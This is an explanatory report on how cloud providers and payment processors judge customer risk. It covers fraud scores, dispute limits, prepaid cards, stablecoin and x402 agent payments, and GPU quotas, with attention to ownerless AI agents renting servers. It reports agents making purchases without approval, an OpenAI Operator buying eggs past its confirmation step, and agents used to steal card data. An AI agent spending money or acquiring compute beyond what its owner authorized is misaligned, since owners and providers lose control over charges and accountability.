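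Logistic regression in this simple form adds each feature's effect separately, but what a feature means often depends on the others. Twenty cards used from one network address might be stolen numbers that a thief is testing, or the cards of twenty people in one office. Stripe moved to models that can represent such combinations, first pairing decision trees with a neural network and then, in mid-2022, using a neural network alone. Dropping the trees without other changes would have reduced recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, by 1.5 percent. The engineers avoided this by building the network from parallel branches. The new design also cut training time by more than 85 percent, to under two hours, so the engineers could test new features several times a day.

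Stripe has since built what it calls a payments foundation model, trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model converts each payment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar payments close together. Stripe's engineers can feed these embeddings into existing fraud models as extra inputs, according to *Stripe’s Payments Foundation Model*, Web Directions' summary of an interview with Emily Sands. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack it wasn't obvious that a method borrowed from language models would work. Payments come in sequences and have some structure, as sentences do, but they have less context and fewer grammar-like rules.

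The clearest published result concerns card testing, in which thieves make small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe reported that the foundation model increased its detection rate for such attacks on large businesses by 64 percent. Since no detection rate can exceed 100 percent, the earlier models caught at most 61 percent of them. Card testing produces many similar payments in quick succession, so this result doesn't show how much better the model is at judging a single payment from an unfamiliar customer.

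Merchants see the result as a score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk by default, and Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more, so they never reach the card network. The score ranks payments by risk, so a score of 75 doesn't necessarily mean a 75 percent chance of fraud. For subscriptions on Stripe's billing system, the model scores only the first payment, but any fixed rules set by the merchant apply to every payment.

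Drapeau wrote that Radar blocked 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. About one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent, so even if Radar had caught every fraud, about half the payments it blocked would have been legitimate.

### When refusing a customer pays

A score becomes a decision only when the provider sets a threshold. Suppose that a good customer is worth V to the provider, a bad one costs it L, and the probability that this customer is bad is p. Accepting the customer is then worth, on average,

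(1 − p)V − pL

Refusing is worth nothing, so the provider should refuse when this average is below zero, which happens when

p > V / (V + L)

If V is $200 and L is $800, the threshold is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. On average, the provider would lose $30 by accepting the riskiest payment in the table, at 23 percent, and earn $184 by accepting the one at 1.6 percent.

The more a bad customer could cost the provider, the lower the threshold should be. If the provider could limit the loss to $200, it could accept anyone with less than a 50 percent chance of being a bad customer, but if it could lose $9,800, it should refuse anyone above 2 percent. Two companies can therefore give an applicant the same score and correctly make opposite decisions.

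Many of the studies that Wickramanayake and colleagues reviewed set L, the cost of a missed fraud, at the amount of the payment. They warn that a model trained this way may miss the small test charges that come before a large fraud. Other studies take the issuer's side and count all the credit left on the card, since a thief who succeeds once can spend the rest. A cloud provider's position is closer to the issuer's, because its authorization is only $1 but it can lose whatever computing the customer uses before a bill fails. Each chargeback also costs US merchants an average of $128 ($82 in internal costs and $46 in fees), according to a 2026 white paper by Mastercard and Javelin Strategy and Research, cited by Chargeflow.

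Providers can also ask for more evidence, such as a 3D Secure challenge. Suppose that 10 percent of good customers give up when challenged and 20 percent of bad ones get through. With the same V and L, the three options are worth:

| Decision | Average value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $200 − $1,000p | below 3% |
| Challenge | $180 − $340p | 3% to 53% |
| Refuse | $0 | above 53% |

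The challenge is now the best choice for many customers whom the provider would otherwise have accepted or refused. The riskiest payment in the earlier table, which would lose $30 if the provider accepted it without a challenge, is worth about $100 with one. Real rates would change the boundaries, but with a reasonably effective check there will usually be a wide middle range of risk where a challenge is the best choice.

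None of these formulas includes harm to anyone except the provider. If an ownerless agent has a valid card and pays every bill, its p is close to zero. If it also rents many servers, its V is high, so by this rule it is among the provider's best possible customers.

### Visa's limits on disputes

Card networks give merchants a further reason to keep disputes low. In a fact sheet on its Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa (2025) defines a monthly ratio for payments made without the physical card:

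ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

One payment on a stolen card can count twice if the issuer reports it as fraud and the cardholder disputes it. The limits and fees below come from Visa's fact sheet and from Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio | In effect from | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
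| Merchant | 2.2% | June 2025 | $8 |
| Merchant, most regions | 1.5% | April 2026 | $8 |
| Acquirer, lower tier | 0.5% | January 2026 | $4 |
| Acquirer, upper tier | 0.7% | June 2025 | $8 |

In most regions, the merchant limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. In Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the ratio remains 2.2 percent and the minimum is 150 reports and disputes, worth at least $75,000. Visa began charging fees in October 2025, but it doesn't charge for a merchant's first breach in twelve months.

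A provider that settles 200,000 Visa payments a month would reach the 1.5 percent limit with 3,000 reports and disputes, and at $8 each it would owe $24,000 for that month. If every fraudulent payment led to both a report and a dispute, 1,500 such payments, or 0.75 percent of the total, would be enough. That is more than seven times the fraud rate Drapeau gave for Stripe, so a merchant with ordinary levels of fraud should stay well below the limit. The $8 fee is also small compared with the $128 average cost of a chargeback. But acquirers have lower limits than merchants, so they have a reason to press a merchant long before it reaches its own limit.

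Visa has a separate limit for card testing. A merchant reaches it when Visa identifies at least 300,000 of its authorization requests in a month as tests, and those tests make up at least 20 percent of all its requests. A signup page that authorizes any card entered into it could attract card testing.

Merchants can reduce their ratio by refunding risky payments before a dispute arrives. Bakouch explained in May 2026 that Stripe can now predict whether a payment is likely to trigger a fraud report or a fraudulent dispute. Under Visa's formula, a refund may prevent the dispute, but a fraud report from the issuer would still count. A customer who pays without complaint adds only to the settled payments in the denominator, so an ownerless agent that paid by Visa every month would slightly improve the provider's ratio.

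### Cards stolen by AI agents

Fraud rates also depend on how many working stolen cards are in circulation, and in 2026 attackers began using AI agents to steal them. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes the findings of the security company Gambit, which recovered an attacker's server. The attacker had used AI agents to break into at least 27 companies and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them. A human operator directed the agents with 1,951 typed prompts, only a few for each target.

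On 30 November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described the theft of another 737,793 cards, this time from three payment processors. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), 400,250 of the cards had not expired and 184,965 came with security codes. A thief with the security code can pass a check that would stop someone who has only the card number. SOCRadar had not seen the cards offered for sale.

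These thefts add little to the total supply so far. Together they account for about 1.34 million cards, or about half a percent of the 269 million stolen cards that Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* (2025) counted as posted online in 2024. But Gambit estimated that its attacker spent only $12,000 to $18,000 on the whole campaign, or two to three cents per stolen card. Manapat had put the black-market price of a card at $5 to $20. Even if most of the cards proved worthless, the attacker could make a large profit, so others have good reason to copy the method.

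Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* follows one stolen card to an AI company. The card was tested on 28 September 2025 at a merchant that card-testing services were known to abuse. It was tested again on 10 October and twice on 21 October, probably as it changed hands. The next day, somebody tried to spend about $200 with it at Anthropic, which blocked the payment. The attempt coincided with a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's models, but Recorded Future could not definitively link the card to the campaign. Anyone who could see the card's activity at other merchants had more than three weeks' warning of the attempted purchase.

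A human attacker or an ownerless agent that rented servers with a stolen card would be committing ordinary third-party fraud. If easier theft brings more stolen cards to signup pages, a payment with the same warning signs should be more likely to be fraudulent. The provider's model will reflect this only after cardholders start disputing the charges.

### Learning from disputes

To train a fraud model, engineers need past payments labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Manapat defined Stripe's prediction target as whether a payment would be "charged back for fraud". Stripe receives many of these labels automatically because it processes the payments. Stripe explained in 2021 that it also uses card issuers' fraud reports, which can arrive before a dispute. Merchants can add labels by refunding a payment and marking it as fraudulent.

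Because disputes take time, recent data is the least reliable. In Manapat's example, engineers training a model on 31 December use payments from January to September, test the model on October's, and leave out the last 60 days, so its newest evidence is two months old by the time it goes into use. Chargeflow recommends waiting at least 90 days before judging whether a given range of scores has worked.

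Labels can also be wrong. A fraudulent payment counts as good if the cardholder never notices it, and a payment the customer authorized counts as fraud if they falsely dispute it.

The payments that a provider blocks leave another gap in its data, because nobody can dispute them. Manapat described engineers who ignore this and retrain a model a year after the first one went into use, with the same method and the same features. The new model performs much worse, because the first one blocked most of the obvious fraud and left hardly any examples of it to learn from. Manapat found that changes in thieves' behaviour didn't explain such a steep decline.

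The remedy is to let a few suspicious payments through on purpose. In Manapat's illustration, a company handles a million payments and blocks those with a score above 50, except for a random 5 percent:

| Score | Payments | Allowed | Fraudulent among those allowed | Estimated fraud in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

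Each allowed payment in the second row stands for 20 similar ones, so the 4,000 observed frauds represent about 80,000. The model therefore identified about 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89 percent. An engineer who counted only observed frauds would calculate a recall of 29 percent, because 4,000 of those 14,000 were above the threshold. The same weights correct the training data, where each of these allowed payments counts 20 times.

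This experiment costs money, since the company knowingly accepts payments that are probably fraudulent. Manapat suggested letting through more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. Stripe still alters the reported scores of a small share of payments to measure its models and collect data for new ones.

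### How the model records a customer who pays

A cloud provider also has to count unpaid bills, which produce no dispute. According to Bakouch, Radar now predicts nonpayment while a customer is still running up usage, so the merchant can demand a deposit or cut off service before the bill is due. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage*, a sales page, puts worldwide losses from refund abuse, free trials and unpaid bills at $200 billion a year. That is about six times the $33.41 billion that Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* gives for card fraud in 2024, which helps explain why Stripe sells predictions of nonpayment as well as of fraud.

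A provider that uses both outcomes labels each customer in a simple way:

y = 1 if the cardholder disputes a charge or a charge fails; y = 0 otherwise

An ownerless agent that causes neither gets y = 0, the same label as the freelance programmer. Manapat's experiment can't correct this, because it recovers the outcomes of payments that the provider blocked, and here the provider allowed the payment and saw a good outcome. More transactions or a better network would only make the estimate of y more accurate.

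Training a fraud model on such agents' payments can even make them look safer. Suppose a provider has had 1,000 customers who connected from a data centre and used a newly issued card, and 100 of their accounts ended in a dispute or an unpaid bill. A model with only those two features would give the next such customer a 10 percent chance of the same outcome. If 1,000 ownerless agents with the same features then open accounts and pay every bill, the rate falls to 100 in 2,000, and the retrained model's estimate drops to 5 percent. A thief with the same features would also get the lower score.

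A provider could train a model on a different label, such as whether a person controls the account. According to Web Directions, Stripe already does something comparable when it uses language models to judge payments that look suspicious but have no definite outcome. But a person or a language model can apply the label consistently only if the provider has decided what evidence shows that no person controls an account. The provider would also need confirmed cases to check the labels against, and card payments don't supply any, because a successful charge looks the same whether or not a person controls the account.

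## Prepaid cards, cryptocurrency and payments made by software agents

A successful charge shows little about who controls an account, but the payment method can show more. A bank issues a credit card after deciding to lend to a particular person or company. A prepaid card may need only a balance, and a cryptocurrency wallet only a secret key. The payment methods a provider accepts therefore affect how much it can learn about a customer, including one that is software.

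### What the first digits of a card show

The first six or eight digits of a card number are its bank identification number (BIN). According to FraudLabs Pro, which sells fraud-screening software, the BIN identifies the issuing bank, its country, and the card's type and subtype, such as gift card or corporate card. A merchant can look the digits up in a database without asking the issuer. Primer, a payments company, can return the result while the customer is still typing, so a merchant could reject a prepaid card before requesting an authorization.

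The databases are incomplete. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists a card's funding type as credit, debit, prepaid or unknown. According to the guide *Block prepaid cards*, GOV.UK Pay, which handles payments for British public services, usually can't tell whether a Mastercard is prepaid, and a service needs Visa's permission to block prepaid Visa cards. A cloud provider that bans prepaid cards will probably accept some by mistake. If a database wrongly listed an ordinary debit card as prepaid, the provider would turn away the customer using it.

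Providers that bill after use worry about prepaid cards because weeks pass between the first check and the bill. Suppose a customer signs up with $50 on a prepaid card and rents a server for $3 a day. The $1 authorization succeeds. After 31 days the provider tries to collect $93, and the issuer declines the charge. If the provider had instead taken the $50 as a deposit, the server would have run for 16 days and stopped, leaving no unpaid bill.

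Stripe's *Free trial abuse* describes people who deliberately choose such cards. One warning sign it lists is a card that passes a $1 check but is declined for a $29 subscription two weeks later. This also happens to honest customers. Recurly, which makes billing software, notes that a non-reloadable card eventually runs out of money, and that an issuer's first approval doesn't guarantee later ones.

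A virtual card is a card number with no physical card, often created for one merchant or one purchase. It can draw on a company's full credit line. If a customer uses a new number for each account, the provider cannot link the accounts by card number. Stripe says virtual cards are hard to screen because legitimate institutions issue them and nothing about the card itself suggests fraud.

Businesses have good reasons to use virtual and prepaid cards. Pliant, a card company, offers virtual cards that work only for AWS, with budgets customers can adjust in real time, so a thief couldn't use a stolen number elsewhere. Prepaid cards also help people whom banks don't serve well. In *Prepaid Visa card not accepted by Azure*, Nanfack (2024) described getting a prepaid Visa card to open an Azure account because credit cards are hard to obtain in Cameroon, but Azure refused it. Stripe's guide suggests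 the less blunt approach of flagging a signup that combines a prepaid card with a VPN and a disposable email address.

Postpaid billing also conflicts with one check that would involve the cardholder. Google Cloud's *Add, remove, or update a payment method* explains that some debit cards require a one-time code from the bank for every online purchase. Google can't use these cards because the customer isn't present when it collects the monthly charge. It therefore asks for a card it can charge repeatedly without anyone approving each payment, and such a card would also keep paying for an abandoned agent.

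### What ten providers accept

Microsoft refuses prepaid and virtual cards for Azure. Oracle refuses both, as well as single-use cards, according to its *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ*. AWS accepts prepaid cards from certain issuers but advises against them because a failed payment can lead to suspension. Google Cloud may refuse prepaid or virtual cards, though an older Google support page ruled out both.

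Smaller hosts vary more in the payments they accept. DigitalOcean refuses prepaid and virtual cards but lets some customers pay in stablecoins. The German company Hetzner accepts no cryptocurrency, according to its *Payment Overview* (2025), while Vultr takes it through the payment processor BitPay. Among companies that mainly rent out GPUs, the processors used for AI, Lambda accepts only major credit cards, according to its *Managing billing*. Runpod's *Billing overview* and Vast.ai's guide *Billing* describe customers buying credit first, with a card or cryptocurrency.

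In the table, "not listed" means the provider lists the payment methods it accepts and cryptocurrency isn't among them. Several providers don't date their rules, so some entries may be older than others.

| Provider | Prepaid cards | Cryptocurrency | Deposit first or bill later | Identity check | Date of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, from listed issuers; discouraged | Not listed | Later; some customers may pay in advance | Personal identity or business licence for UnionPay signups in China; other document checks unknown | Undated; UnionPay rule February 2025; advance payment January 2026 |
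| Google Cloud | Often no | Not listed | Later; one-time prepayment with some methods | Details must match the card issuer's; document check unknown | Undated |
| Microsoft Azure | No | Not listed | Later | Phone and card for a free account; document check unknown | Undated |
| Oracle | No | Not listed | Later | Contact and card details; document check unknown | Undated |
| DigitalOcean | No | Stablecoins, for some customers | Later; deposit for some AI services | Payment details; document check unknown | July 2026; identity rule March 2026 |
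| Hetzner | Unknown | No | Later; prepayment possible | Sometimes an identity document or a card prepayment | July 2026 |
| Vultr | Unknown | Yes | Customers can add funds; whether they must is unknown | Payment method; document check unknown | Undated; funding guide November 2024 |
| Runpod | Yes; $100 minimum advised | Yes | Deposit; organizations usually pay later | Possible check before the first cryptocurrency payment; otherwise unknown | November 2026; payment methods undated |
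| Lambda | No | No | Later, weekly | Card details; document check unknown | Undated |
| Vast.ai | Unknown | Yes | Deposit | Unknown | Undated |

Every provider in the table that refuses prepaid cards outright normally bills customers later. Both GPU companies that require a deposit accept cryptocurrency. This fits the idea that providers restrict payment methods mainly to avoid unpaid bills, although ten companies are too few to prove it. Runpod is still somewhat cautious about prepaid cards. It advises depositing at least $100 at a time with one, while other new customers can start with $10.

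Alibaba Cloud refuses prepaid, virtual and gift cards and accepts each bank card on only one account at a time, according to its *Payment FAQ* from January 2026. The card thus helps Alibaba limit repeated signups as well as collect money.

### What a deposit replaces

AWS offers prepayment as a convenience alongside postpaid billing. Its *Using Advance Pay* (2026) describes selected customers adding funds that AWS later applies to their invoices. Runpod and Vast.ai require customers to deposit money before using their services. Runpod stops a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero. It deducts charges every five minutes, so a customer spending at the default limit of $80 an hour would run up less than $7 between deductions.

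A provider with so little at stake has little commercial reason to ask who is paying. Under the earlier refusal rule, it should accept everyone if a bad customer costs it nothing. Card deposits leave some risk because a cardholder can still dispute them, but cryptocurrency deposits remove that risk. Salad, which also rents out computing, tells customers that it can't reverse or refund cryptocurrency payments once they settle. Vast.ai refunds unspent credit to customers who paid by card but not to those who paid with cryptocurrency.

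According to Hetzner's *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024), a customer asked for verification can either send a copy of a government identity document or prepay with their own credit card. Hetzner says the prepayment confirms a valid payment method in the customer's name. That is weaker evidence of identity than a passport, but the card issuer does know the cardholder. Hetzner doesn't accept cryptocurrency deposits, which would protect it equally well from an unpaid bill but wouldn't give it the customer's name.

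Vultr asks every customer for a payment method, partly because it "helps verify your identity", and accepts cryptocurrency through BitPay. A cryptocurrency wallet has no issuer to confirm the customer's details, so a Bitcoin payment helps verify identity only if BitPay or another intermediary has checked the payer. DigitalOcean likewise says in *Payment Methods* that it uses payment information to verify identity and keep out spammers and bots. When a customer connects a wallet, DigitalOcean asks for a name and address and takes $25, which it credits towards future bills. This payment confirms that the wallet works but doesn't verify the customer's name.

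Some providers add a check before they accept cryptocurrency. Runpod tells customers to complete any required know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who they are, before their first cryptocurrency payment. Cloudfanatic, a small host, accepts Bitcoin only from customers who have already paid once by another method, such as PayPal or a card. This ties the wallet to an account already known to a financial company.

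The blockchain is a public ledger of cryptocurrency payments. Screening software uses it to trace the coins a provider receives back through earlier wallets, looking for links to theft, fraud or people under sanctions. This can catch a thief who pays for servers with stolen coins, but it can also flag an honest shopkeeper who unknowingly accepted those coins from a customer. If the coins came from lawful work and have no such links, the software has no reason to flag them, whether a freelancer or an agent did the work.

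Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, usually have to identify their customers, as banks do. An investigator who traces a payment to an exchange may find a name, but the cloud provider that received the payment normally sees only a wallet address. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address. A freeze would stop an ownerless agent from paying, and the provider would then notice an empty balance. The issuer would first need a reason, such as a court order or a reported theft.

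### Paying without an account

An agent can also pay for each request as it makes it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published a system for this called x402 in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web response code reserved in the 1990s but rarely used. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, argues that cards suit agents badly because card payments have fixed fees, settle slowly and require opening an account.

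Stablecoin Insider sets out the usual sequence. For an agent buying a few minutes of computing, it would go like this:

1. The agent asks a server for the computing.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, and the tokens and blockchains it accepts.
3. The agent chooses one of the options and signs a payment with its wallet's secret key.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
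5. The server, or an intermediary called a facilitator, checks the signature and collects the money.
6. The server supplies the computing and a receipt.

Cloudflare's *x402* says that customers can pay this way "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". The seller therefore has no signup to screen and no debt to collect, and it faces no chargebacks if the payment is in a stablecoin. None of the six steps identifies a responsible person. The signature proves that the payer controls the wallet, but an agent with no owner could control one as easily as a company's agent.

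The system is in use, though for small sums. Spark's *x402* cites Coinbase figures of 165 million transactions as of April 2026, worth about $50 million, and 69,000 active agents. That is an average of 30 cents a transaction and roughly $725 an agent, enough to rent a modest server for several months. But a few heavy users may be raising the average per agent, and the figures don't show how many of the agents have owners.

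In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation had begun work with 40 members, including AWS, Google, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard. Peyton Rice, who runs payments and fraud prevention at AWS, wrote in the announcement that agents were becoming "first-class participants in digital commerce". AWS doesn't list x402 among the payment methods for its bills, and its membership doesn't mean that it rents servers this way. According to the announcement, x402 can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. If an agent pays by card, the cardholder can be held responsible, so accountability depends more on what the agent pays with than on x402 itself.

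Stripe has a rival system, the Machine Payments Protocol. The Machine Herald (2026) reports that Stripe introduced it in March with Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. In April, Stripe announced "streaming payments". According to Subscription Insider, the system measures a customer's use of an AI service and collects tiny stablecoin payments as the use occurs. A cloud provider that charged this way would extend credit for seconds instead of weeks. A stablecoin payment on Tempo, like one made through x402, identifies a wallet, so the seller would need another source for the owner's name.

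### Agents that spend an owner's money

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token that the network ties to a cardholder's permission. The agent presents the token at checkout, and the issuer authorizes the payment much as it would any other. The cardholder is still responsible for the bill. In the x402 announcement, Mastercard's Sherri Haymond mentioned a version called Agent Pay for Machines and described agents as tools that "people and businesses" use to get work done.

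Google's Agent Payments Protocol requires every purchase to carry a cryptographically sealed record of the user's original instruction, according to MEXC's *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026), a repost of a column by Steven Boykey Sidley. The record lets others check that the agent's purchase matches what the user asked for, and the user who gave the instruction is responsible. An agent with nobody to instruct it should have no valid record, so this is a rare payment system that could refuse a purchase because the agent has no owner. But a digital signature shows only that someone held a key, so the record is only as reliable as the identity check behind that key.

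Even an agent that has an owner can make a purchase the owner didn't approve. Sidley recounts how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs for delivery. It bought some for a total of $31, and the confirmation step that OpenAI had built to prevent this didn't appear. A merchant would find a dispute over such a purchase hard to classify, because the card was genuine and the cardholder's own software used it, but the cardholder never approved the charge.

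Stripe's Link, a consumer wallet that Stripe says has more than 250 million users, tries to prevent this by asking the consumer to approve each payment. Subscription Insider reports that Link then issues a one-time card for the task, so the agent never sees the consumer's real card details. The consumer is plainly responsible for such a payment. Oracle's ban on single-use cards, read literally, would still exclude it, even though there is better evidence that a person consented to it than there is for an ordinary monthly charge.

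### An agent opens a hosting account

Since April 2026, an agent has also been able to open a hosting account and pay for it. Cloudflare (2026) describes how this works through Stripe Projects, a service that lets developers and their agents buy software and hosting from many companies. A user signs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells an agent to build, say, a website. The rest can happen without the user visiting Cloudflare:

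1. The agent reads a catalogue of services and chooses what it needs.
2. Stripe vouches for the user's identity to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare creates an account for that user and returns credentials that the agent can use. If the user's email address already has an account, the user must first give the agent access.
4. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number.
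5. The agent buys a domain name and puts the website online.

The user remains the customer. Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms, and Stripe says that the services run in accounts the user owns. By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, though Stripe later let users set a separate limit for each provider. One agent ran up a $6,531 AWS bill scanning a hobbyist network. A $100 limit would have stopped it at less than 2 percent of that amount.

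Providers have welcomed agents as customers. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the hosting company Vercel, says on Stripe's page that "your customer is increasingly the agent, not just the human behind it." The database company Prisma says that an agent could previously write an application but then had to wait while a person signed up, confirmed an email address and typed in a card number. Those steps were also among the few points at which a provider could expect a person to be involved.

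Cloudflare loses much of the evidence an ordinary signup provides. The agent has no form to fill in, so Cloudflare can't measure typing speed or show a puzzle. It should also expect the agent to connect from a data centre, which makes such a connection weak evidence of fraud. Instead, it has what Stripe tells it about the user. This may be better evidence, because Stripe can see how the same person has paid other companies. But Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's role, and a platform that has confirmed only an email address can't confirm much else about the user.

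If the user later dies or forgets the project, the payment token may keep working, and every payment would still match the name Cloudflare has on file.

### When software at the checkout is ordinary

Shops are preparing for agents too. Subscription Insider reported in May 2026 that Stripe and Google would let businesses sell inside Google's Gemini app and the AI Mode of its search engine. The same article cited doubts about demand, since only 8 percent of US digital shoppers completely trusted AI and 17 percent completely distrusted it. But by late 2026, consumer agents able to make purchases had millions of users. Raj Parekh of the Monad Foundation, which supports a blockchain and so stands to benefit from the trend, wrote in the x402 announcement that agents already buy computing for people and businesses.

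This makes automation a weaker warning sign. Suppose the agents of ten million people each make one purchase a month, and 1,000 ownerless agents do the same. A merchant that could perfectly recognize software at the checkout would find about one ownerless agent among every 10,000 buyers it flagged. It would also inconvenience the ten million customers whose agents were doing what they had asked.

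Stripe therefore tries to separate good automation from bad. Bakouch wrote in May 2026 that customers' authorized agents and malicious bots are both "nonhuman traffic making purchases", and that Radar now gives payments on Stripe's checkout page a bot score. Merchants can use the score to stop software from buying up limited-edition goods, or to send a rapid series of orders to a person for review. Bakouch also mentions exploiting promotional prices and getting around purchase limits, but an ownerless agent that rents one server at the advertised price doesn't commit any of this abuse.

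A provider could instead look for proof of an owner, such as a signed instruction or Stripe's confirmation of the user's identity, and question customers who have neither. For now, those customers would include the freelance programmer, who entered a card number in March and has let AWS charge it every month since.

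## Quotas, GPU requests and spending limits

A provider that doesn't know who is behind an account can still limit how much money it could lose on that account. The freelance programmer's website needs one small server, and a new AWS account allows little more than that, so AWS would lose only a small sum if the April charge failed. Providers raise these limits for customers who use the service and pay for it. An ownerless agent that wanted many GPUs would have to build up the same record of use and payment, or request a higher limit.

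### How large an unpaid bill can grow

The most a provider can lose on an account that never pays is roughly:

exposure = price per hour × number of machines × hours until the provider collects or stops the service

If a customer rents eight GPUs at $3 an hour each and the provider bills after 30 days, or 720 hours, the provider's exposure is 3 × 8 × 720 = $17,280. With 64 GPUs it is $138,240. A quota limits the number of machines, a ban on GPUs keeps the hourly price low, and earlier billing shortens the wait. The table shows how the exposure changes with the wait.

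| When the provider collects | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | $17,280 | $138,240 |
| After 7 days | $4,032 | $32,256 |
| At each $500 of use | $500 | $500 |
| At each $500, with usage records six hours late | $644 | $1,652 |
| From a deposit, every five minutes | $2 | $16 |

The customer with eight GPUs reaches $500 in about 21 hours, and the customer with 64 reaches it in less than three. A deposit that covers only part of the bill protects the provider less. If the provider holds $5,000 and still bills after 30 days, it could lose $12,280 on the customer with eight GPUs and $133,240 on the customer with 64.

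If a charge fails and the provider gives the customer with 64 GPUs ten more days to pay while leaving the machines running, the provider risks another $46,080.

Charging early protects a provider less well against stolen cards. Over 30 days, the customer with eight GPUs would generate 34 charges of $500. The cardholder could dispute all of them, and at $128 per chargeback the provider would lose about $4,350 on top of the $17,000. But the cardholder could notice the theft on the first day instead of after a month.

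Under the refusal rule for card payments, a provider with $17,280 of exposure can accept a fraud risk of at most 1.1 percent if a good customer is worth $200. Cutting the exposure to $500 raises that maximum to 29 percent.

These figures use list prices, as prosecutors' and providers' figures usually do. The provider's real loss is smaller when it has machines to spare, because an idle machine costs it much less than the list price. When GPUs are scarce, the provider loses the rent another customer would have paid.

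### What a new account may rent

Google's free trial offers $300 of credit to spend within 90 days. According to Google Cloud, trial users can't add GPUs to a machine, request a higher quota, run Windows Server or buy from Google's software marketplace, and they may not mine cryptocurrency. When the credit or the 90 days run out, Google closes the billing account and stops everything running on it. One trial therefore provides at most $300 of ordinary computing, although someone can get more by repeating the trial.

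Upgrading to a paid account removes the ban on GPUs, but new paid customers still have a GPU quota, which often starts at zero at the largest providers. The AWS figures in the next table come from the European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, and the Azure figures come from the China edition of Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. Defaults may differ elsewhere, though an answer to Singhal (2025) on Microsoft's Q&A site said the limit for one GPU family in the eastern United States probably also starts at zero.

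The table also includes Fireworks AI, which runs and trains language models for other companies. The GPU figures from Fireworks AI's *Rate limits* apply to training jobs. AWS sets its quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs), and a small GPU machine uses four.

| Account | GPUs at the start | Other starting limit | How the limit rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, trial | None | $300 over 90 days | Customer must upgrade |
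| Google Cloud, paid | No number published | Some accounts have a processor limit across all regions | With use, or on request |
| AWS | None | 5 vCPUs of standard machines per region | With use, or on request |
| Azure Machine Learning | None | 24 to 300 processor cores per region | On request |
| Vultr | Unknown | Cap on the number and cost of machines | On request |
| Runpod | As many as the spending limit allows | $80 an hour, paid from a deposit | With account history, or on request |
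| Fireworks AI | 32 of each of three types, once a payment method is on file | Prepaid credit | Not with higher spending |

AWS warns that a new or little-used account may have a lower quota than these published defaults. On Azure, moving from a trial to pay-as-you-go removes the trial's spending limit but does not change the quotas, as a volunteer moderator explained to JR JR (2025) in *Upgraded my Azure subscription from trial to pay-as-you-go*.

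AWS used to give new accounts higher GPU limits. Cloudsoft's *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance limits*, an older guide by a software company, lists the documented defaults for a new account as 128 vCPUs in each of the main GPU families, enough for 32 small GPU machines, and 1,152 vCPUs for standard machines. Cloudsoft called limits a useful precaution against someone who hijacks an account to mine cryptocurrency. AWS may have later cut the GPU default to zero for that reason, but GPUs have also become harder to get.

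A regional quota is weak on its own because a customer can use it again in every region. Someone allowed eight GPUs in each of ten regions could run 80. Google therefore also gives new accounts a global GPU quota, according to Google Cloud's list of quotas, and the lower of the two limits applies. Google gives a different reason for having quotas at all, to protect other users from unforeseen spikes in demand.

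Companies that rent out GPUs for prepaid credit can be less strict about how many GPUs a customer rents. Runpod's spending limit of $80 an hour allows 26 GPUs on the first day, at $3 an hour each. Runpod says the limit protects customers from misconfigured or runaway software. It doesn't cap total spending, so a customer who stayed just below it for 30 days would spend nearly $57,600, all of it paid in advance.

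Fireworks AI has replaced its spending limit with prepaid credit, except for older accounts that still pay afterwards. Its earlier documentation said that the monthly limit was there "to prevent fraud" and grew as a customer spent more. Fireworks AI suspended accounts that reached the limit and stopped all their work. A new customer with a card on file can now train models on up to 96 GPUs, while a new AWS customer with a card may get none. The comparison isn't exact, because a training job probably gives the customer less freedom than a rented machine, and a miner would have little use for it.

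### Asking for a GPU

Suppose the programmer's client wants the website to answer questions with a small language model, which needs one GPU. The programmer's quota is zero, so AWS won't start the machine. The programmer opens the quota page and enters four things, following AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*:

1. the service, here Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines;
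2. the region;
3. the name of the quota, "Running On-Demand G and VT instances";
4. the new limit, which is 4, because the machine uses four vCPUs.

The number is the new total rather than the increase, so a customer who already has a limit of eight and wants to run three such machines would enter 12. On Google Cloud, the programmer would choose the GPU model and region, enter a number of GPUs, and make another request for the global quota, according to Google Cloud's *GPU quota requirement*.

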